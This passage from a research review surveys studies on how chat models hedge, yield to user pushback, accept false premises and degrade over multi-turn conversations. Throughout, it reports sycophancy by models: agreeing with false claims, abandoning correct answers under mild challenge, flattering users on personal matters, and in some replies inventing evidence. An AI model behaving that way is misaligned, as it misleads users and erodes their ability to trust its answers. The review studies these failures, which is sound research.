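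*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a related failure in a puzzle game. A person describes a piece, and a model has to pick it out from 24 similar ones and place it. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how probable each piece was. Vaguer descriptions made the models less certain, as they should. Adding look-alike pieces greatly increased the errors, from 19% to 50% in the comparison the researchers highlight, but hardly changed the stated probabilities. A model often moved its confidence to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. Hedges that accurately reflected the models' confidence would therefore have missed many of these mistakes.

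### How readers respond to hedges

Experiments on how people use confidence information from AI systems predate chat models. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that people followed recommendations more often when the system displayed high confidence, but their decisions got no better. The people struggled with the same cases as the system, so their own judgment was no better when it warned them of low confidence. For hedges in text, researchers usually cite "I'm Not Sure, But...", a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, but they describe its findings in conflicting ways. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging made people less willing to accept answers without making them more accurate, whereas Tao and colleagues cite it as evidence that reliable hedging can improve accuracy.

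*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) studied how people rely on language models in English, French, German and Japanese. The participants were 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all also fluent in English. They saw hard geography questions, each with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. Each person did this 30 times in English and 30 times in the other language. The 60 questions came from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), and the task came from another of Zhou's studies.

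When the opening words expressed strong certainty, people relied on the model 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely even more on plain statements than on strong expressions of certainty. Models mostly produce plain statements, so leaving out a hedge has much the same effect as claiming to be sure.

Japanese speakers often soften their statements, and GPT-4o did too. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak. But bilingual readers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges did little to protect them.

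This experiment can't establish that people "overrely", the word used in the title, because participants never saw the answers and so had no chance to trust the right ones more than the wrong ones. Rathi and colleagues calculated the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often confident answers were wrong in a separate multiple-choice test. For GPT-4o, the risk was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. But GPT-4o's confident English answers were right 89% of the time and people relied on such wording only 66% of the time, so their reliance doesn't look excessive. The concern is much stronger for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose confident answers were wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German.

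An experiment must show people both right and wrong answers to find out whether hedges reduce reliance only on the wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues did this with recordings from the puzzle game. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 almost never hedged on their own in this game, so the researchers added the hedges themselves. They showed each of 210 people in the UK one version of the model's messages. The participants could accept a move, undo it, ask the model to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of the moves were correct.

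| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Many of these messages repeated the user's description, so a user who had asked for "the pink piece" read that the model had placed the pink piece. Saying exactly which piece the model had placed prevented many errors without losing correct moves. Naming the piece works much like stating an assumption. Adding hedges to the messages about wrong moves then helped by about the same amount again. With both changes, people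 did nearly as well as those who could see the board, which is a change to the interface rather than the wording.

A real product couldn't hedge this way, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges. The version based on the model's own uncertainty is closer to what a product could do, but it made people doubt correct moves too. At these rates, people would accept about four fewer wrong moves and about seven fewer correct ones per 100 moves than with the description alone. The sample was too small to show that either change was more than chance. People could also ask the model to check a move, so doubting a move didn't necessarily mean rejecting it.

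This version was also a harsh test of hedging because the hedges carried almost no information about which moves were wrong. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, but so were 64% of all the moves, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. GPT-4.1's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on these moves, compared with 0.65 on the full set of recordings. A model whose uncertainty better predicted its mistakes could produce a result anywhere between this one and the one with perfectly placed hedges.

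### Fixed disclaimers and routine hedges

Many chat products always display a notice that the model can make mistakes. Critics often object that people stop noticing a warning they see every time, and that a model that hedges everything will teach its users to ignore its hedges. Even if readers notice it, a warning on every answer can make them more cautious overall but can't help them decide which answers to check.

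Evidence that people learn to ignore such warnings is weaker. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short paragraphs of advice about money, health and AI. The paragraphs had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in ordinary or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. People rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. But the 3.12 came from paragraphs with no disclaimer, which suggests that people were not answering the question as intended. Todkar also reports "banner blindness" to AI warnings, based on a difference between 3.11 and 3.12. The study didn't vary how often people had seen a warning, so it can't show that repetition makes warnings less effective.

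A larger experiment suggests that warnings can fail even when people notice them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, a 2026 study, 669 people wrote about their political views and worked with paragraphs that an AI had drafted for them. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. Some warnings were specific, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Because these writers had to acknowledge the warnings, they are unlikely to have overlooked them out of habit. They may simply have liked the AI's paragraph better, and people might respond differently to a warning that a factual answer could be wrong.

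The Japanese results fit the idea that people discount hedges they see often, but they reflect the norms of a whole language rather than experience with a chat model. Experience with a particular system probably matters as well. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of a model's predictions more than its stated confidence did. People who run the code a model writes can learn how reliable its hedges are, but someone who asks about a medicine may never learn whether the answer was right.

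Hedging only some answers could also make the rest look safer than they are. In the puzzle experiment, when hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when no message was hedged. When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, acceptance of the wrong moves left unhedged fell from 51% to 37%. Both comparisons rest on few moves. Participants also judged recordings without learning how the moves turned out, so neither comparison shows what people would conclude from a missing hedge after weeks of using the same model.

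## Do chat models challenge users' mistakes and accept correction of their own?

Chat models often go along with a false claim built into a question. When a user doubts a model's answer, some models drop correct answers and others keep wrong ones. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy, and some call the opposite failure stubbornness. Reducing one can make the other worse, so a test that measures only one can be misleading.

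### Questions built on a false claim

"How do I protect myself from 5G radiation?" is a request for advice, but it assumes that the radiation is dangerous. Researchers call such an assumption a presupposition. As with the question about Einstein's Nobel Prize, answering directly would mean accepting it.

The strength of a presupposition can vary, and Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether that matters. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, and used five versions of a query about each. For the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the versions might run as follows:

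- neutral: "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?"
- mild: "I think cracking my knuckles is giving me arthritis. Could that be right?"
- unequivocal: "Which studies show that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?"
- writing request: "Write an article about how cracking your knuckles causes arthritis."
- writing demand: "I need an article proving that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, with citations."

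They tested six models on these in December 2025, both with reasoning (intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer) switched on and with it off or at its lowest setting. With reasoning on, the share of false claims that the models failed to challenge ranged from 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B, a small downloadable OpenAI model). These averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so the failure rate for prompts that do presuppose the false claim is probably higher. For the writing demands, the failure rate was 37% to 70%.

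Some of these failures are less worrying than others. Someone who demands a one-sided article may be preparing for a debate, and a model that writes it has followed an instruction rather than accepted a false claim. Replies that took no side also counted as failures. Most of the claims came from a game that rewarded people for writing deceptive ones, and a language model wrote most of the queries, so users' own questions may be easier for models to handle. Still, Sathyanathan and colleagues cite studies from 2025 on general knowledge and politics that also found models poor at rejecting false premises.

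Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and some of the improvement on false claims came from models disagreeing more in general. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B rejected 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims.

The researchers also read 240 replies, from two of the models, that supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning, yet the final answers tended to sound confident. In 43%, it left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training models to reach a single final answer makes this worse.

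*Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes tests in which models of the GPT-4 generation went along with illogical medical requests even though they had the knowledge to object.

### When a user questions an answer

The April 2026 experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues tested for both of these opposite failures in the same conversations. It used 2,511 ordinary maths problems alongside the 2,600 with no definite answer. Each model answered every problem, and the researchers then continued each conversation in three separate ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by questioning the model's specific answer ("Are you sure that 12 is correct?"), and by suggesting a wrong one ("Shouldn't it be 36?").

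The table gives the first answers, then the results for the solvable problems after a follow-up. Where the results differed between follow-ups, it shows the range.

| Model | Right at first: solvable | Right at first: unsolvable | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
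| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o kept almost all its answers, including 72% to 77% of its wrong ones across the two sets of problems, so a user who correctly suspected a mistake would usually have got the same wrong answer again. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its errors on solvable problems, but it had made few. On these figures, asking it "Are you sure?" about every solvable problem would correct roughly 80 wrong answers and spoil about 1,000 right ones.

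Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at keeping right answers while reconsidering wrong ones. On solvable problems, though, it replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer at least as often as it corrected one, based on only about 50 mistakes. It was also easy to mislead when a problem had no solution. After the two neutral follow-ups, it withdrew a third to nearly half of the numbers it had wrongly given. When the user suggested 36, it withdrew only 13% and answered 36 to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. The suggestion drew every model except GPT-4o towards 36.

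Many of the first answers to unsolvable problems were less careless than their scores suggest. The researchers had told the models to put a final answer in a box, which encourages them to give a number. Outside the box, Claude mentioned the difficulty in about 70% of its wrong replies and Phi-4 in about 42%, so a person reading the whole reply would often have had some warning. These percentages come from a simple automatic classifier that was right three quarters of the time.

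The scoring may also exaggerate how often models abandoned right answers. A reply with no boxed answer counted as incorrect, so a bare "Yes, I'm sure" could have counted as abandoning a right answer. This might be why Mistral kept 92% of its right answers when the follow-up named the answer, which invites the model to repeat it, but only 64% after "Are you sure?" However, an appendix table suggests that the main text may understate how often DeepSeek abandoned right answers. The table puts its accuracy on solvable problems after the follow-ups at 37%, while the rates in the main text imply about 62%.

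The users in this experiment were scripts with a single line. They suggested 36 for every problem and gave no reason for doubt. A wrong answer that fitted the problem, such as one produced by forgetting to carry a digit, would probably have misled the models more often. Most of the models were already old in April 2026, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models differ in how they fail than of how any current model fails.

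### How much an objection should count

When a user asks "Are you sure?", the question adds no information about the arithmetic, but it may be weak evidence of a mistake. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much a challenge should lower the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer (odds of 4 to 1) and the user proposes a different one. If users are three times as likely to do this when the model is wrong as when it is right, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%. The model should then keep its answer but express more doubt.

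Suppose the user now repeats the objection in capital letters. The odds that the model is right should barely change, because someone who believed the other answer a minute ago would repeat it whether or not it was true. Then the user pastes in a textbook passage, of a kind twenty times as likely to turn up if the model is wrong. The odds fall from 4:3 to 4:60, a probability of about 6%, and the model should change its answer. How far the odds move depends on how much better the new material fits one answer than the other.

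Users don't need such evidence when they correct a model's misreading of their words. In a dispute about arithmetic, the model can redo the calculation, which produces new evidence even if the user has offered none.

Many tests of sycophancy give the model no evidence and only count how often it changes its answer. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces its own test, criticises an earlier one, SYCON Bench, for this. In SYCON Bench's debate setting, the user repeats the same disagreement for five rounds without giving a valid reason, so a model that never changed its position, even for a good reason, would get a perfect score.

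Two other 2026 papers measure both failures, giving in to a user's mistake and resisting valid correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests how four small downloadable models respond to "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and to a reference note containing real evidence. It also presents that evidence as the user's own opinion. Its main finding is that methods that make a model resist pressure can also make it resist good reasons.

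*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives a model both a user's unsupported claim and a supplied text. The two point to different answers, neither of them the model's original one, so the reply shows which of the three the model followed. The researchers deliberately made the texts contradict the facts, and they count a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer, so a model that rightly distrusted a false text would score badly. The test therefore measures whether a model follows a source, which is useful for a product that answers from a company's files, but not whether the model can judge the source.

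### Newer models under pressure

The largest recent experiment suggests that models do not have one general tendency to give way. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 short conversations with eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each conversation, the model answered a question, the user added one line, and the model answered again. Models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice, so the researchers also ran every conversation without the user's line and subtracted those changes to isolate the effect of the user's words.

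In one set of questions, the model judged whether the narrators of 240 short moral stories had acted wrongly. Some of the users' lines stated the opposite opinion, while others challenged the model's verdict without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of line added to the rate at which four of the models changed their verdicts.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion, fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
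|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Models' ranks when users asked "Are you sure?" were almost uncorrelated with their ranks when users gave an opinion (the average correlation was −0.01). Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers in either case. Sonnet 5 would look steadier than Sonnet 4.6 in a test built around "Are you sure?" but less steady in one built around opinions. This probably explains part of the disagreement between published rankings.

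A stated opinion influenced models' verdicts much more when those verdicts were already inconsistent. Huang and Zhang first asked each model about the same story 21 times without the opinion. The opinion's effect was about 40 points larger on stories where the model's verdicts had been split than on stories where all 21 agreed. Giving way on a close moral question may be reasonable, but Sonnet 5 sometimes did so even when its earlier verdicts had been unanimous. It had judged all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, but changed its verdict to "wrong" after one sentence of disagreement.

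Moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models a calculation, where they could tell whether a changed answer was a correction. In the task, a short program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model says whether one of them ends above a given number. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation and gave up its wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. It showed its working in 15% of replies when the user had said nothing, and in 70% to 91% under most of the politely worded objections. Those recalculations usually reached the right answer.

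Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 percentage points. When it replied to a stated opinion without showing any working, it switched its answer 98% of the time. Both models would look easily swayed if we only counted changed answers, but Haiku was deferring to the user while the other model was checking its work.

Most of the models, including these two, ran with reasoning switched off. A model that had worked through the problem before first answering might benefit less from being challenged. Huang and Zhang also tested replacing Sonnet 4.6's answer with a complete, correct calculation. Objections then made the model abandon the answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often, compared with 17 to 32 when the conversation contained just the result. But a calculation with one wrong step also made the model less likely to abandon the wrong answer it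 led to, and when the researchers tried new problems, it was uncertain whether correct calculations still helped.

Other 2026 results are broadly consistent with this. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and abandoned 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments when a user made a false counter-claim. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 abandoned 18% of its correct judgments.

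Models are not always swayed more by users who sound more certain. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares five kinds of pressure, labelled statement, authority, social, belief and conviction, on models that handle both images and text. Statement pressure affected the models' reasoning most and conviction pressure least, whether the pressure came in one message or over several. Huang and Zhang likewise found that the effect of a user's opinion did not grow steadily with the confidence the user expressed. The problem seems to be that models are influenced by unsupported assertions even when the user doesn't insist.

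### Sycophancy in ordinary use

Outside experiments, users often ask about their own lives, where there is no reference answer and the model hears only one side. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to check about 38,000 such conversations from March and April 2026. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typical cases included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong based only on the user's account, and helping someone interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

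The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user did not. Pressure from the user probably explains some of this difference, but so do the grading criteria. One criterion was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, which it could fail only if the user challenged it.

To test newer models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In the conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wavered when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented scenarios of this kind, but other parts of the training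 changed too, so the company does not claim the scenarios caused the improvement.

A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, put people's requests for advice to eleven models and compared the answers with those of human advisers. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), summarises the study largely from press reports. Human advisers had endorsed the person's behaviour 39% of the time. The models did so "49%" more often, which news outlets have reported both as a ratio and as a difference in percentage points. The models' average would be about 58% on the first reading and about 88% on the second. Lee argues for the higher figure. On some 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had judged the writer to be at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

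The same study included an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again, which may explain why training on users' ratings can reward agreement.

Anthropic's own reports on its 2026 models show sycophancy falling. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes about 4,100 sessions in which another model probed the new one in simulated situations and a judge model scored the results. The new model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. Anthropic warns that such scores depend on the choice of scenarios, so they are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic also calls the model "less honest under pressure", but this refers to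 system prompts that ask it to assert falsehoods, not to users who argue with it.

Whether Claude Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 depends on the definition of sycophancy. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had improved markedly, but in Huang and Zhang's moral stories, a user's stated opinion shifted Sonnet 5's answers almost nine times as much as Sonnet 4.6's. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's September card defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and a model can flatter less while still giving way to a contrary opinion.

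Reducing flattery may also make models too negative. Anthropic scores models on being a "wet blanket", meaning a tone that is too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on this than Sonnet 4.6, and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5. Two comparisons can't establish a link, but they are a reason to measure both flattery and negativity.

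## What happens to a wrong guess later in the conversation?

A wrong guess can distort the final answer even after the user has supplied the missing fact. In simulated conversations from 2025, models lost about 40% of their score when the user gave the details of a task one at a time instead of all at once. Some newer models lose less, but most still score lower when the details come one at a time.

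A chat model processes the whole transcript before each reply, including its own earlier replies. A school maths problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can turn a guess into a lasting error. Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

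The researchers split the problem into five messages. The user asks how long before Jay is ready, then says that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. With invented replies, the error might develop like this:

1. After the fourth message, the model fills a gap by assuming that no snowballs melt.
2. It gives a full answer, three hours, without mentioning the assumption.
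3. The fifth message arrives. The model now processes "three hours" along with the user's facts, and nothing marks it as a guess.
4. The model fits the new fact around the old answer. In three hours, 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 72 minutes, so it answers four hours and 12 minutes. But snowballs also melt during the extra 72 minutes.

If the model had written "three hours, if none of them melt" in the second step, the fifth message would have plainly contradicted it.

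### The split-instruction experiment

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were to write Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, answers to maths problems, table captions and document summaries. Each task had roughly 100 instructions, and each model attempted each version of an instruction ten times.

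The models received an instruction either in its original form, as a list of all its pieces in one message, or one piece per turn. In the last version, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Models kept 95% of their original score with the list, so the rewording did little harm. With one piece per turn, every model did worse on every task, including the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The scoring nevertheless favoured this version, because the model could try an answer at every turn and only its best attempt counted.

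The paper gives the drop both as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, and as 39%. A fall from 90% to 65% is a relative loss of only 28%. The researchers got 39% by calculating the share of its score that each model lost on each task, then averaging those shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, lost 63% of its score on software commands and 16% on captions.

The 90% and 65% scores are too high as averages over all six tasks. Averaging all the scores in the paper's results table gives about 67 for complete instructions and 40 for split ones. That is a loss of 27 points, or 40%, so both published drops are about right.

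Laban and colleagues (2026) also asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across the ten runs of an instruction, roughly its score on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the difference between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points.

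Suppose a model always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its average score and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. If splitting the problems leaves it always solving six and never solving four, its average and aptitude fall to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine in six or seven runs out of ten, its average is again about 60, but its aptitude is still 90 and its unreliability rises to 90. The models in the experiment were closer to this last case.

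These measures can make a general decline look like inconsistency. When answers are simply right or wrong, a problem that a model solves in two to eight of ten runs gets the maximum unreliability score of 100. A model whose chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every problem would keep nearly all its aptitude score. The high aptitude scores do show that the models could still solve most of the split problems.

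In a smaller test with 31 longer instructions, splitting each instruction into just two pieces raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 points to 49. Splitting it into eight raised it to 71.

### Evidence that early answers persist

Laban and colleagues blame premature answers for much of the loss. On code and maths, models averaged 64 when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation and 31 when they did so in the first fifth. However, the conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. If the researchers measured timing as a share of the turns that took place, a correct first answer always counted as late, which could explain much of the difference.

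The length of the answers is better evidence that models add to an old answer instead of starting again. On most of the tasks where the researchers measured it, answers grew with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer.

The researchers also tried two remedies on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In one, the user finished by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restating every requirement. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier requirements each time they added a new one.

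| How the user gave the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of all the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating all the requirements at the end recovered about half of the loss. Repeating them at each turn recovered 31% of it for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. A product could not easily automate the final restatement, because there is no way to tell in advance which turn will be the last, but users can restate all their requirements when they notice a problem.

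GPT-4o scored 91 when a conversation opened with the full list of requirements and 77 when they were restated in full after its own failed attempts. The model had all the requirements in both cases, so the earlier turns still lowered its score. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to combine their requirements into one instruction, then paste that into a new conversation. A system prompt telling GPT-4o that details might be missing and that it could ask for them raised its score only from 59.1 to 60.2.

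In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own replies cause later errors. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last answer again. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Successes had been more than twice as common as failures, so the average score over all six tasks rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

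Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on software commands but lowered them by 13 points on code, perhaps because the earlier code contained useful work. Some answers would have changed on a rerun even without edits, so Li and colleagues also compared edited and unedited reruns of 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small downloadable model. The edited versions still scored 36 points higher.

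Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had lowered the score, and replaced one reply at a time. Among the conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, 48% had at least one reply whose replacement made the wrong answer right. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and some answers would have changed by chance. Most replacements made no difference. A bad reply can therefore ruin a later answer, but deleting all the replies also discards useful work.

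The same thing happens in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked for code that used a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier reply in the transcript, it wrote correct code.

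Old replies also have fewer chances to do harm in real conversations. Huang and colleagues found that 36% of users' later messages made sense on their own. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, GPT-5 often judged the next answer to be as good or better.

### A user who never objects

The simulated user in the split-instruction experiment almost never corrects the model. If the model's answer of "three hours" is wrong, the user still moves on to the next fact. Between people, moving on would imply that the listener accepted the answer, so the simulated user gives the model misleading evidence that its guess was right.

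Some real users behave this way. Someone who asks for a database query may not be able to tell that the query is wrong, and someone else may add the missing detail without complaining. The experiment is a fair test of what models do for these users. It can't show how often real conversations end in a wrong answer, because many users object when they see a mistake, as programmers often did in Baumann and colleagues' logs. It also can't show whether objecting would have helped. Models sometimes keep wrong answers when questioned, and Shaikh and colleagues found that one sign of trouble made another more likely.

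Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, but they also think it underestimates the problem in ordinary use. Their simulated user always supplies every necessary detail, never misunderstands a term and never gives up. But real users rarely spread a simple request over five messages, and they can say "no, that's wrong" after the first bad answer. These differences could make the experiment overestimate the problem instead. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the 39% is a poor guide to how much quality real users lose.

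### Rival explanations

Forgetting earlier details seems to explain little of the models' poor performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that retrieved facts from the conversation. Its average score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5, compared with 86.9 for complete instructions. Most of the conversations were also short enough for the models to process easily.

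Models do neglect some earlier turns. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from the latest turn, and only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns. Forgetting may therefore matter more when the user supplies a lot of material.

Liu and colleagues prefer a different explanation, a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer. They argue that when details are missing, a model answers as if it were talking to an average user, and may then take the next piece of the user's request as approval of its guess. To fix this, they had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request before the main model answered. This raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with just over 90 when the original instructions were complete.

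The result doesn't favour this explanation over the persistence of early answers. The main model received only the rewritten request, so the rewriting both clarified what the user meant and removed the model's old answers. Both explanations can also be true, since a mismatch can produce the wrong guess and the transcript can then preserve it.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the information needed to understand the user is missing. That may be true early in a conversation, but in these tests the user has supplied all of it by the end. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask while details were missing, and to answer the split version as they would answer a complete one. On maths, the training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. These models could already solve the problems,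 so the loss came from how they behaved during the conversation.

The wording of the pieces can matter too, especially when a product searches for documents before answering. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions that each require several facts to answer into pieces, and tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations. Scores fell by 17% without a search and by about 12% when the product searched using all the user's messages so far. With several search methods, most or all of the loss appeared when the researchers reworded the question as a list, before they spread it over several turns.

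Even when the search had found all the necessary passages for both the whole question and the question split across messages, models scored 11.6 points lower on the split version, so better searching would not remove the whole problem. Restating the whole question fully restored performance for some search methods but only partly for others.

### Users who change their minds

Users also revise requests and move on to related tasks. A user might look for a restaurant in New York, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with known answers and invented earlier requests that led up to them. Each conversation ended with the original problem, so the researchers could check the answer automatically.

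The table shows the percentage of final answers that GPT-5.5 got right. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation, so the last row involves six changes.

| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made one complete request | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changed details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
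| Switched tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 performed well when users explicitly changed a detail. This is encouraging for correcting wrong guesses, although these users were changing their own earlier statements rather than an assumption the model had made. Switching tasks did the most harm on maths and database queries, perhaps because the model must drop part of the old request and keep the rest. On search, adding details did more harm than all three changes together, and the researchers do not explain why. The software results come from only 50 problems, so a difference of a few points means little.

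Tack and colleagues also asked the older GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted in the maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two switches. Losing track of the request was only part of the problem. When the researchers restated the current request in full at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single request.

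New requests can also damage work that was already right. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code over eight turns as the requirements changed. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so newer ones may do better.

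### Has the effect shrunk?

It probably has for some of the newest models, but by less than a comparison between studies suggests. Li and colleagues repeated the split-instruction test on the original six tasks and found these losses:

| Model | Points lost when the instruction was split |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
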